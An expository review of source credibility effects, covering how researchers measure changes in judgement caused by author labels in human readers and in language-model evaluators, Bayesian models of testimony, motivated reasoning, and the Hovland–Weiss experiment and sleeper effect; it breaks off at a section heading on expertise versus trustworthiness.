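# Source credibility effects in human readers and in language models used as evaluators

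## How the effect of a source on a judgement is measured

Source credibility is how competent (expertise) and honest (trustworthiness) a reader believes a source to be. Source credibility effects are changes in how readers judge a message that depend on who supposedly wrote it. Psychologists have studied these effects in people since the 1940s. Researchers have recently begun to look for them in language models, because institutions now use these models to score, rank and label text. Popov (2026) notes in *Same Text, Different Filename* that leading economics journals adopted an AI reviewing tool, Refine.ink, in 2026 as a step in assessing manuscripts.

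In an invented example, a local newspaper prints this argument: "The city should make its buses free. With fewer cars the roads would wear out more slowly, and the savings on repairs would cover much of the cost." Half of the readers see it signed by a Bus Users' League and the other half by a Drivers' Association. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rates the argument's strength at 7.0 on average and the second at 5.5. The signature is a *source label*, a statement shown with a text, true or false, of who wrote or endorsed it. Researchers measure the *source effect*, which is the change in a judgement of a text when only its source label changes. In this example, the source effect is 1.5 points.

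### One text, several labels

The comparison works only if readers are assigned labels at random. If they chose for themselves, bus passengers might pick the League's version, and the 1.5 points would reflect who chose each version. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Nobel and novice*, which used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate at the same institute. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua, so the name changed the pool of reviewers. For their main comparison, the team therefore used only reviewers whose invitation named no author, and varied only the name on the manuscript.

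The measured effect can also depend on whether one reader sees several versions. Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which a language model rated the same policy argument under a series of attributions, normally with seven conditions in one conversation. When the ratings changed, the design could not show whether the model was reacting to the source or to the contrast with the previous turn. The follow-up study put each rating in a separate request.

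Most experiments draw on three conditions. In the blind condition, the text has no source label. In the correctly labelled condition, the label is true. In the swapped condition, the label is deliberately false, for instance when a machine's text is presented as a person's. Swapping is necessary whenever the sources wrote different texts, because readers who prefer a poem correctly marked "human" to another correctly marked "AI" may simply prefer the better poem. Exchanging the labels on the same poems separates the effect of the label from the effect of the poem's quality. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested both people and language models in all three conditions, using the same literary passages. Huber and colleagues needed no false label because both people they named had really written the paper.

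The wording of a label needs as much care as its placement, because a brand name or a famous surname carries a reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour work presented as their own. They used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" and left out all product names, because a model that gave a higher score to work labelled "Claude" might have been responding to Claude's general reputation.

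### Bonus or penalty

The bus argument scored 7.0 under the League's name and 5.5 under the Drivers' name. The explanation for that gap depends on how readers score the text when they see no name. If these blind readers give it 5.5, the League's name raises the score by 1.5 points and the Drivers' name has no effect. If they give it 7.0, the Drivers' name lowers the score by 1.5 points and the League's name has no effect. A blind score of 6.2 would mean that the League's name raises the score and the Drivers' name lowers it, and a blind score of 8 would mean that both names lower it.

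Huber and colleagues could separate the bonus for a laureate from the penalty for an unknown author because some reviewers got the manuscript without a name. Of these reviewers, 48.2% recommended rejection. The figure fell to 22.6% when reviewers saw the name of Smith, the laureate, and rose to 65.4% when they saw the name of Inoua, the unknown author. The gap of 42.8 percentage points is therefore a bonus of 25.6 points for Smith plus a penalty of 17.2 points for Inoua.

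The results of Chae and colleagues show that the gap between scores under two source labels can be misleading without a blind baseline. Their ten models rated sets of story ingredients on scales from 1 to 7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets labelled as its own about 0.30 points above sets labelled as another model's, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the gap was 0.32. Compared with its blind scores, however, Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets 0.28 points higher under the "own" label and almost the same under the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 scored them almost the same under "own" and 0.34 points lower under "other". A third model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored sets lower under either label. A study without a blind condition can show which source scored higher, but not whether a label raised or lowered scores relative to anonymity. Loi accepts this limit for the follow-up study, which compared only named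 sources.

Assumptions about the source can still affect a blind score. A reader of an unsigned text may guess who wrote it from its style or subject, and may judge it more harshly because it has no name on it. The blind score is a baseline for comparison, and there is no reason to treat it as correct.

### A constant preference or an interaction

A single text cannot show whether readers favour the League in general or only when it writes about buses. Researchers therefore use at least two sources and at least two texts, and pair each source with each text. Suppose they attribute a second argument, for more parking in the city centre, to the same two sources, and readers in two towns rate both arguments.

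| Mean strength rating, 0 to 10 | Town 1, free buses | Town 1, more parking | Town 2, free buses | Town 2, more parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus Users' League | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Drivers' Association | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Gap between the sources | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Town 1 has a constant preference, because the League's name adds 1.5 points whichever text it appears under. Town 2 shows a *source-by-text interaction*, meaning that the size or direction of the source effect depends on the text. The average gap in Town 2 is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the label had no effect there. A researcher who tested only the bus argument would find no difference between the two towns.

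The arithmetic behind the table is short. Write each mean rating as

rating = m + a(source) + b(text) + c(source, text)

where m is the overall level, a the general standing of the source, b the quality of the text and c whatever belongs to that particular pairing. Subtracting one source from the other on the same text removes m and b. Subtracting the gap on the second text from the gap on the first removes a as well, and only c is left. For Town 1 this gives 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, for Town 2 it gives 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. As Loi argues, neither a fixed liking for a source nor a fixed difference between two texts can produce a result other than zero, alone or together.

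Such reversals occur in real data. Popov gave three language models the same documents and changed only the filename. On a scale from 0 to 10, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored files "from Chen" an average of only 0.05 points lower than files "from Sergey". But it scored the Chen version 0.24 points higher on a model answer to an exam question and 0.35 points lower on an extract from a popular book.

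An interaction can come from the scale, because a text that already scores 9.8 has little room for a bonus. Popov chose texts of middling quality for this reason. An interaction also does not show why readers respond differently to the sources. Readers in Town 2 may reward *source-message fit*, meaning how well a message matches what they expect the named source to say, or they may think that the League knows about buses and the drivers know about parking. Both explanations would produce the same table, and only an experiment that varies expertise and expected position separately could distinguish them.

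### Four different judgements

So far the readers have rated the strength of an argument. Researchers studying source effects also measure other judgements, and it is easy to confuse them when reading the results. They may measure *belief in a claim* (would lower repair bills really cover much of the cost?) or *agreement with a position* (should the city make buses free?). They may measure the *interpretation of a statement's meaning*. If the same two sentences came from the Drivers' Association, a reader might take them as irony or as a first step in bargaining over parking. Researchers may also ask for a *rating of argument strength or quality*, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion or how good the writing is.

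A result on one of these measures does not carry over to another, because one can change without the other. A driver may find the argument for free buses strong and still oppose them. An engineer's name gives a reader who knows nothing about road maintenance some reason to believe an estimate of repair costs, but it does not make the conclusion follow any better from the reasons given. If the label changes what a reader takes the sentences to mean, the two groups are judging slightly different claims, and that alone may explain a difference in their agreement.

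Even among ratings of quality, the measured effect depends on the question asked. In the study by Huber and colleagues, reviewers answered six standard questions about the manuscript, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all six compared with the blind version. Inoua's name reliably lowered them on only three: whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions, and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Chae and colleagues found effects in opposite directions when they repeated their experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the model's own work raised its novelty score by 0.24 points and lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

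### How large is the effect?

When the judgement is a yes or a no, the plainest measure is the gap in percentage points. Suppose 60% of readers accept the bus argument under the League's name and 50% under the Drivers' name. The gap is 10 points. An odds ratio compares odds instead, where the odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no: 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the League, 0.50/0.50 = 1 for the drivers, hence an odds ratio of 1.5. Cohen's h puts both shares through a transformation that stretches the two ends of the percentage scale, and then subtracts:

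h = 2 arcsin √0.60 − 2 arcsin √0.50 = 1.77 − 1.57 = 0.20

Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed the measure, suggested reading 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

The three measures part company near the ends of the scale. A rise from 5% to 15% is also a gap of 10 points, yet its odds ratio is 3.4 and its h is 0.34, which reflects the fact that acceptance has tripled. Odds ratios in particular invite misreading. The rejection rates of 65.4% and 22.6% in the peer review experiment give an odds ratio of about 6.5, although reviewers rejected the paper only 2.9 times as often under the unknown name. (The corresponding h is 0.89.)

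For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the effect as a difference in points, but how much a given difference matters depends on the spread of the scores. In Popov's first experiment, most of the average label effects were around 0.1 or 0.2 points out of 10, and the models scored every document between 2.5 and 6.8. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the largest difference a filename made to a single document's score was 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between the model's highest-rated and lowest-rated documents.

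### Language models as evaluators

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can follow written instructions as a result. A *language model evaluator*, also called an LLM judge, is a language model asked to score, rank, label or choose between texts. The instruction, or prompt, contains the task, the text and usually the form of the answer. Popov asked for a writing quality score from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and added, "Do not elaborate, just return the number." The source label can appear in the instruction, above the text or in a filename, and its position may matter. In a small side test with one document and one model, Popov found that a filename crediting Claude raised the score by 0.69 points when the text was in the prompt, sent through one service, and lowered it by 0.28 when the model opened an uploaded file.

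Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can return a score of 5.8 on one call and 5.5 on the next. Each call costs very little, and a researcher can collect ten thousand scores in a day. But these scores all come from the same model, whereas each human reader brings a different history to a text. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that all responses from one model version share the same parameters and training history, and that treating them as separate participants makes a result look far more certain than it is.

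Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, put numbers on the problem. Seven models judged ten times over whether an answer to a question was correct. If ρ stands for the correlation between two ratings of the same item by the same model, N ratings carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.8, ten calls are worth 1.22 independent ratings, and no number of further calls can push the figure above 1/ρ, or 1.25. On the main part of their test, ten actual ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Adding different models helps less than one might hope, since they tend to make the same mistakes: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the worth of a panel of nine models at between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes.

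Repeated calls are still useful for precisely estimating one model's average score for one text under one label, which may be the figure that matters to a company relying on that model. They cannot show that the effect would hold for other texts or other models. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a practical companion to the review, Lin advises researchers to plan their studies around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the number of responses. The tests for bias in Popov's second experiment likewise treat each of the 30 writing assignments behind the texts as a single observation, although the experiment produced 25,920 scores.

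## How much a source should count: the Bayesian account

It can be reasonable to trust an engineer's estimate of repair costs more than a stranger's, so a source effect is not necessarily a mistake. Bayesian probability theory offers a standard for how much more to trust the engineer. It treats a belief as a probability between 0 and 1 and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much that probability should change given new evidence. Bovens and Hartmann applied the rule to scientific instruments that may be faulty in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), and extended the model to human witnesses in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

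### A model with three numbers

Take the claim from the bus argument that savings on road repairs would cover much of the cost of free buses. The model needs three numbers:

- h, the reader's probability that the claim is true before hearing from the source
- r, the probability that the source is reliable on this subject
- a, the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were unreliable

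In this model, a reliable source always asserts the claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source's assertions have no connection with the truth, so the probability that it asserts the claim, a, is the same whether the claim is true or false. The model also assumes that the truth of the claim does not affect whether the source is reliable.

Suppose the reader starts at h = 0.3 and hears the claim from the city's road engineer, with r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. In 1,000 such cases the engineer is reliable 800 times. The claim is true in 240 of those cases, and she asserts it in exactly those 240. In the other 200 cases she is unreliable and asserts the claim 100 times, and in 30 of these it happens to be true. She therefore asserts it 340 times in all and is right 270 times, so the reader's belief should rise from 0.3 to 270/340, or 0.79. In general,

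P(claim | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

The denominator covers all cases in which the source asserts the claim, and the numerator covers those in which the claim is also true. If the same claim came from an anonymous leaflet with r = 0.2, the resulting probability would be 0.39, not much above the prior.

The model treats a source as either infallible or random, though no real source is either. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) defends this simplification as a minimal picture that a reader can form of an unfamiliar source. A reader who sets r at 0.8 is unsure which kind of source it is, and so treats each of its statements as fallible. But the model combines incompetence and dishonesty in one number, although they are separate parts of source credibility.

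### What the source would have said anyway

The number *a* describes a source's leanings. The Bus Users' League would probably claim that free buses save money whether or not they do, so its *a* is 0.95. The Drivers' Association would rarely make that claim without good evidence, so its *a* is 0.05. The reader has little confidence in either group and sets *r* at 0.2 for both.

| Source of the claim (h = 0.3) | r | a | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust in the source afterwards |
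|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road engineer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Anonymous leaflet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Bus Users' League | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Drivers' Association | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The Drivers' Association is making a *statement against interest*, a message that goes against its source's interests or usual position. It raises the reader's belief almost as much as the engineer's statement does, although the reader trusted the drivers far less to begin with. The League's statement barely changes the reader's belief.

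The low value of *a* needs to be justified, however. Loi points out that an unexpected position does not by itself show that the source holds it or loses anything by taking it. Speakers also concede weaknesses on purpose, because audiences take the concession as a sign of honesty. A reader who suspects this tactic should use a higher value of *a*, which removes most of the drivers' advantage.

When a is low, an odd claim can also become more convincing than a plausible one if several independent sources make it. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this "too odd not to be true" reasoning in the chapter *Testimony* of their book (2003). Suppose each source has r = 0.2 and unreliable sources pick a claim at random, so that a equals h. One source raises the probability of a claim with h = 0.5 to 0.60, and that of a claim with h = 0.1 to only 0.28. When three independent sources agree, the first claim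 reaches 0.77 and the second 0.83, because three unreliable sources would rarely pick the same odd claim by chance. If all three copied one press release, they would count as a single source.

### Judging the source by the message

The last column of the table comes from the same count of cases. Of the engineer's 340 assertions, 240 came from the cases in which she was reliable. The reader's trust in her should therefore fall from 0.8 to 240/340, or 0.71. In general,

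P(reliable | report) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

It follows that a source gains trust when the reader's probability for its claim, h, is greater than the probability that an unreliable source would make that claim, a, and loses trust when h is smaller.

A second reader, who already thinks the claim likely (h = 0.8), hears the same engineer. Both readers begin with r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. Their beliefs about the claim move closer together, from 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.79 and 0.97. But the sceptical reader's trust in the engineer falls to 0.71 and the other reader's rises to 0.86, so they now disagree about how reliable she is, though neither has made an error. If she next makes an unrelated claim to which both assign a probability of 0.5, the sceptical reader should raise it to 0.85 and the other to 0.93.

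People make this inference in everyday life. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. People worry about the sender if the message comes from a family member, but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would be much less likely to ask.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied the same logic to the news media in a 2006 theory. If readers cannot check a story, they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports agree with what they already believe. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy then has a reason to slant its reports towards its audience's expectations, even if every reader wants only the truth.

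Judging a source by one's own uncertain beliefs is somewhat circular. Merdes and colleagues contrast it with judging a source by its record, as when a manufacturer compares pregnancy test results with the pregnancies that follow. For most claims, readers have no such record. Merdes and colleagues also simulated readers who revise belief and trust after each report from the same source, and concluded that the model does not solve the problem of establishing a source's reliability from scratch. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine h, r and a, but a reader who starts with badly mistaken values can apply it correctly and still end up with mistaken beliefs.

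### Testing the model on people

The Bayesian account predicts a source-by-text interaction. The effects of source and content multiply rather than add, because an unreliable source weakens whatever evidence it passes on. Even overwhelming evidence can raise belief only so far if the reader doubts the person reporting it.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested this on 97 school students in Wales. The students read short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker argued that a drug was safe because studies had found no side effects. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews". The students then rated how convinced the listener should be. A better source and more experiments each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than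 the sum of their separate effects.

A second experiment measured changes in the readers' own beliefs. The 120 participants, all university students, read an argument that an energy drink works, which came from either a consumer watchdog or the same kind of email. The strong version offered test results, the weaker one praise from athletes, and the weakest little more than the drink's bubbles and name. The source had a reliable effect only on the version with athletes' praise, which changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, in which a better source can add more or less to an argument depending on how convincing the argument already is. Because the account allows for such different results, the experiment is only a weak test of it. The finding is evidence against a rule that simply adds the effects of source and argument,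 but many other rules would also produce an interaction, and nobody measured how reliable the students thought the watchdog was.

Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, did measure such beliefs. In the summer of 2015 he asked 252 American voters how trustworthy and politically expert they considered five presidential candidates. They also estimated how likely different kinds of politician would be to support a good policy and a bad one. In a series of dialogues, they then learned that a candidate had supported or attacked an unnamed policy, and judged how likely the policy was to be good. Madsen calculated what that judgement should be from each person's earlier answers, so he had no free parameters to adjust.

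The participants thought that an untrustworthy and inexpert politician had an 18% chance of supporting a good policy and a 71% chance of supporting a bad one. Support from such a politician is therefore evidence against the policy. The basic Bovens and Hartmann model cannot produce this result, because its worst source is merely random and its reports never lower belief in a claim. On average the participants gave Donald Trump 18 out of 100 for trustworthiness and 20 for expertise. With these averages, Madsen's formula predicts that Trump's support should leave a policy with a 31% chance of being good, down from 50%. The participants' average answer was also 31%. Support from Bernie Sanders raised the figure to 65%. (More than half of the participants were Democrats.)

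The predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in average judgements, but only 46% of the variation in individual judgements when a candidate supported a policy and 32% when a candidate attacked it. Only part of the unexplained variation is noise, which arose because some participants misunderstood the questions about probabilities. Men and women also reacted differently to Hillary Clinton's position on a policy, although they gave her similar ratings for trustworthiness and expertise, which suggests that something other than her credibility influenced them.

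The results of a second experiment, with 511 participants, departed more clearly from the model. Participants heard from Sanders and the Republican Jeb Bush in turn. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief, but in three of four comparisons it did, and the politician named last seemed to carry more weight. Madsen's results show that people's reactions to a politician roughly follow from their opinions of that politician, but not that those opinions are accurate.

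### When the source stops mattering

Suppose that the Bus Users' League publishes its calculations, with traffic counts, the wear that each car causes and the price of resurfacing a street. A reader who can check all of this has much less need to ask how reliable the League is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, made this point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts come to believe it because of that evidence. An expert's opinion is therefore a sign that good evidence exists. Someone who already has the evidence gains nothing from the sign:

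P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say in such a case that the argument *screens off* the opinion. The opinion does not screen off the argument, because a reader who knows only that an engineer believes the claim can still learn a great deal from her reasons.

The equation holds exactly only if the reader has everything the expert relied on and can judge it as well as the expert can. The League's figures may all be correct even if its calculation leaves out the wear that additional buses would cause. An experienced engineer would notice the omission, and an honest one would mention it, so the author's identity is still some evidence of whether anything is missing. Some steps in an argument also depend on professional judgement that a lay reader cannot reproduce.

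Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on party cues, which are source labels that identify the party behind a statement. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. This makes sense if people use the party as a substitute for facts they lack.

A reader can often see from the text how well a set of reasons supports a conclusion. The text then screens off the source, so a large source effect on ratings of an argument's strength is hard to justify. A source effect on belief in a claim is much easier to defend, because the text usually does not show whether the reasons are true.

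Loi uses this difference to argue that evaluators should not always ignore sources. Ignoring them suits a proof that the evaluator can check line by line, he argues, but most claims are testimony, which people have to accept or reject without checking it themselves. Ignoring the source then discards evidence, and needs as much justification as any other policy. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term *epistemic vigilance* for the abilities people use to guard against misinformation from others, such as asking whether a speaker is competent and why the speaker is making the claim.

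Even preschool children show such vigilance. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarises experiments in which they watched two people name familiar objects, only one of them correctly. The children later preferred to learn the name of a new object from the person who had been right. Children also expect a specialist's knowledge to have limits. In the model's terms, they learn r from a person's record and do not assume that it is the same for every topic.

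Philosophers disagree about whether trust always needs such a record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two camps. Reductionists hold that people can use other sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and inference from experience, to justify relying on testimony. Anti-reductionists consider testimony a source of justification in its own right. Their dispute concerns where a reader's starting value of r may come from, which Bayes' rule does not specify.

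### Telling motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating

Suppose that a Democrat trusts a report more when a Democratic senator endorses it. This may be *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion and not only by the wish to be accurate. But the Democrat may also sincerely believe that Democratic senators are better informed, and so set r higher for them. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes the difference with a sum:

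log odds after = log odds before + weight of the evidence + φ × motive

The odds are the probability that a source is truthful divided by the probability that it is not. The weight of the evidence is the part that Bayes' rule prescribes. The parameter φ measures how strongly a person's wishes distort the result, and is zero for a perfect Bayesian.

Changing the party label may affect both of the last two terms, because it changes both what the reader would like to be true and what they have reason to infer. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this objection to two standard designs. One attributes the same information to a friendly or a hostile party, and the other describes the same research methods as leading to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Both designs assign readers at random, but the assignment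 changes more than their motivation, so a difference between the groups does not prove that motivation caused it.

Thaler solves this by making the evidence uninformative. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime and racial discrimination in hiring. For each question, they gave a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they had to judge which source had sent it.

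By the participants' own estimate, each source had a 50% chance of sending either message, so a Bayesian could learn nothing about the source from the message, however strong their political views. Theories such as Gentzkow and Shapiro's, in which readers differ only in their prior beliefs, also predict no change in trust. Yet on average, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that did not. The difference was statistically reliable on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists. It is weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary party label's effect is due to motivation, because real news is seldom designed to be uninformative about its source.

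Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more realistic material. They gave 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present each one as favoured by either side. They varied only the order of the information, showing the endorsements either before or after a reason for or against the proposition. The order makes no difference to a Bayesian, but if partisans dismiss unwelcome reasons, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first, because party loyalty can then affect how people judge the reason.

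An endorsement from the participants' own party changed their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but it had no more influence when it came first than when it came later. So the participants relied heavily on the party label, but there was no sign that it distorted how they took in the other information.

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a valid test has to manipulate the motivation itself. Little and Nunnari's second study came close to this. It randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, with no party labels. Some learned their side before reading the information and others afterwards. People assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it, by about 7% among those who learned their side afterwards and nearly 12%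 among those who learned it beforehand. Knowing which side they would argue therefore affected how people processed the information, whereas party endorsements had not.

The two sets of results are compatible. Thaler removed everything except motivation and found a moderate effect, while Little and Nunnari left the ordinary reasons for trusting a party in place and could not detect additional distortion. Given both results, a large effect of party labels is not a safe measure of bias. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier research does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

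Neither design can detect a motive that influenced the reader before the experiment began. A reader may update correctly from h = 0.8 but have chosen 0.8 only because she wanted the claim to be true.

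## Expertise and trustworthiness: experiments on human readers

In the 1930s, Irving Lorge and C. C. Curtiss asked people how much they agreed with short quotations, and varied the name given as the author. People agreed more with a quotation when it was attributed to someone they respected. The usual explanation was *prestige suggestion*, the idea that respect for the named author simply transfers to the quotation.

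Solomon Asch disputed this explanation in 1948. One of the quotations was Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing", which Americans liked better under Jefferson's name than under Lenin's. Asch asked students to explain what the sentence meant. Those who saw Jefferson's name tended to think of peaceful political change, and those who saw Lenin's name thought of violent revolution. Asch thought the two groups had judged different statements, so the difference in agreement need not involve bias.

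His objection is strongest for short, vague sentences. A full article with facts and a definite conclusion is harder to reinterpret, and a researcher can later ask readers about the issue without mentioning the article or its author. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, psychologists at Yale, designed an experiment of this kind.

### The Yale experiment of 1951

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, used articles on four then-current controversies. Each article had two versions, which drew on much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions. Either version could end with the name of a trusted or a distrusted source, and the researchers chose sources that could plausibly have taken either side. Every student read four articles, two attributed to trusted sources and two to distrusted ones.

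The students, who were taking a history course, first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which also asked how trustworthy they considered a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, Hovland appeared as a guest lecturer and handed out the articles as material for a talk about newspaper reading. The students gave their opinions immediately after reading and again, without warning, four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, so the main results come from 244 readings.

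In the table, the percentage after each source is the share of students who rated it trustworthy beforehand. Net change is the share of readers who moved towards the article's position minus the share who moved away from it.

| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change at once, trusted / distrusted | Net change after four weeks, trusted / distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should antihistamines stay on sale without a prescription? | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* (95%) | A mass-circulation picture magazine (6%) | 23% / 13% | 16% / 20% |
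| Is a practicable atomic submarine possible now? | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1%) | 36% / 0% | 20% / 14% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | *Bulletin of National Resources Planning Board* (81%) | A right-wing newspaper columnist (17%) | 23% / −4% | 11% / 12% |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | *Fortune* magazine (89%) | A film-gossip columnist (21%) | 13% / 17% | 3% / 10% |
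| All four questions | | | 23% / 7% | 12% / 14% |

Immediately after the reading, the trusted sources had changed more than three times as many opinions as the distrusted ones. Most of the difference came from the articles on submarines and steel. On cinemas, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*, but the difference was only one student, with about 30 readers on each side.

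The students also judged the quality of the articles. They called the author fair in 66% of readings when the source was a trusted one and in 55% when it was not. They thought the facts justified the conclusion in 58% of readings with a trusted source and 42% with an untrusted one. The readers' own opinions mattered about as much, since 62% of those who already agreed with an article thought its conclusion was justified, compared with 43% of the rest. The source's effect on these ratings is harder to defend than its effect on opinions, because students could check whether the facts in the article supported its conclusion.

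On a quiz about the facts in the articles, students answered 84% of the questions correctly for trusted sources and 82% for distrusted ones, so careless reading does not explain the results.

Hovland and Weiss suspected that the gap arose mainly because the distrusted names reduced persuasion, but the experiment had no condition without a named source to test this. The paired sources also differed in several ways. Oppenheimer knew more physics than the editors of *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 had political reasons to distrust a Soviet newspaper regardless of its expertise.

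### The sleeper effect

Within four weeks, the trusted sources had lost almost half of their influence and the distrusted sources had doubled theirs. Hovland had seen something similar during the Second World War, when he, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on some of the soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the *sleeper effect*, in which a message that people at first discount gains influence with time. They thought the soldiers had distrusted the motives behind the film, and later remembered its content but not where it came from.

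Simple forgetting does not explain the Yale data well. Among readers who distrusted a source and had not shared its position, 55% could still name the source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that people may still know the source but no longer think of it when the topic comes up. If so, reminding them of the source should restore their distrust.

By the early 1970s most social psychology textbooks presented the sleeper effect as established, but the evidence for it was weak. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions and in people with certain personality traits. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven experiments with 656 participants, using messages such as one arguing against routine medical check-ups. Messages from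 a source with low credibility showed no increase in persuasiveness over about two weeks, although the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. In the experiments that also tested a credible source, its message lost influence among participants who had not received counterarguments beforehand.

Gillig and Greenwald then reviewed the earlier studies and found that none had reported a statistically significant rise in influence for a message from a distrusted source. The significant result was always a difference between how the trusted and distrusted messages' influence had changed, which a decline for the trusted message alone could produce. Researchers now distinguish an *absolute* sleeper effect, in which a discounted message gains influence, from a *relative* one, in which it loses less influence than a message from a trusted source.

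Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They reported results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Cohen's benchmarks for d are the same as for h, with 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The persuasive effect of discounted messages rose by 0.08 over time, but people who had received no message changed by the same amount. The effect of messages from credible sources fell by 0.21, so on average there was only a relative sleeper effect.

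An absolute effect appeared only when the message was persuasive and the reason for discounting it was strong enough to suppress its influence at first. That reason also had to come after the message, and readers needed the ability or motivation to think about what they had read, for instance because the topic affected them or they saw the message more than once. When the last two conditions, on timing and readers, were both met, the average gain was 0.25. In the other combinations of timing and readers, the gain was not reliably different from zero.

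These results make a sleeper effect unlikely for an ordinary byline. Disclaimers stating, after the message, that it was wrong led to an average gain of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for sources with low credibility. When readers learned about the low-credibility source last, the gain was 0.09, with a margin of error that included zero. The disclaimers always came last, so timing may explain part of their larger gain.

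The evidence on memory is thinner. In the 11 data sets that measured memory, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people could recall the reason for discounting the message. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the speaker's identity just before asking for their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that a distrusted speaker's influence fell by 0.21 with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is reliably different from zero.

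Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, applied the idea of the sleeper effect to warning labels on false news headlines. Belief in the headlines rose again within two weeks, although placing the warning before the headline should have prevented a sleeper effect. Trust in a source can also have a delayed effect. Kumkale and Albarracín had speculated that readers who organise their memory around the speaker would later recall the speaker better than the arguments. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, reported such a case, in which weak messages from credible sources became more persuasive with time.

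### Which matters more, expertise or trustworthiness?

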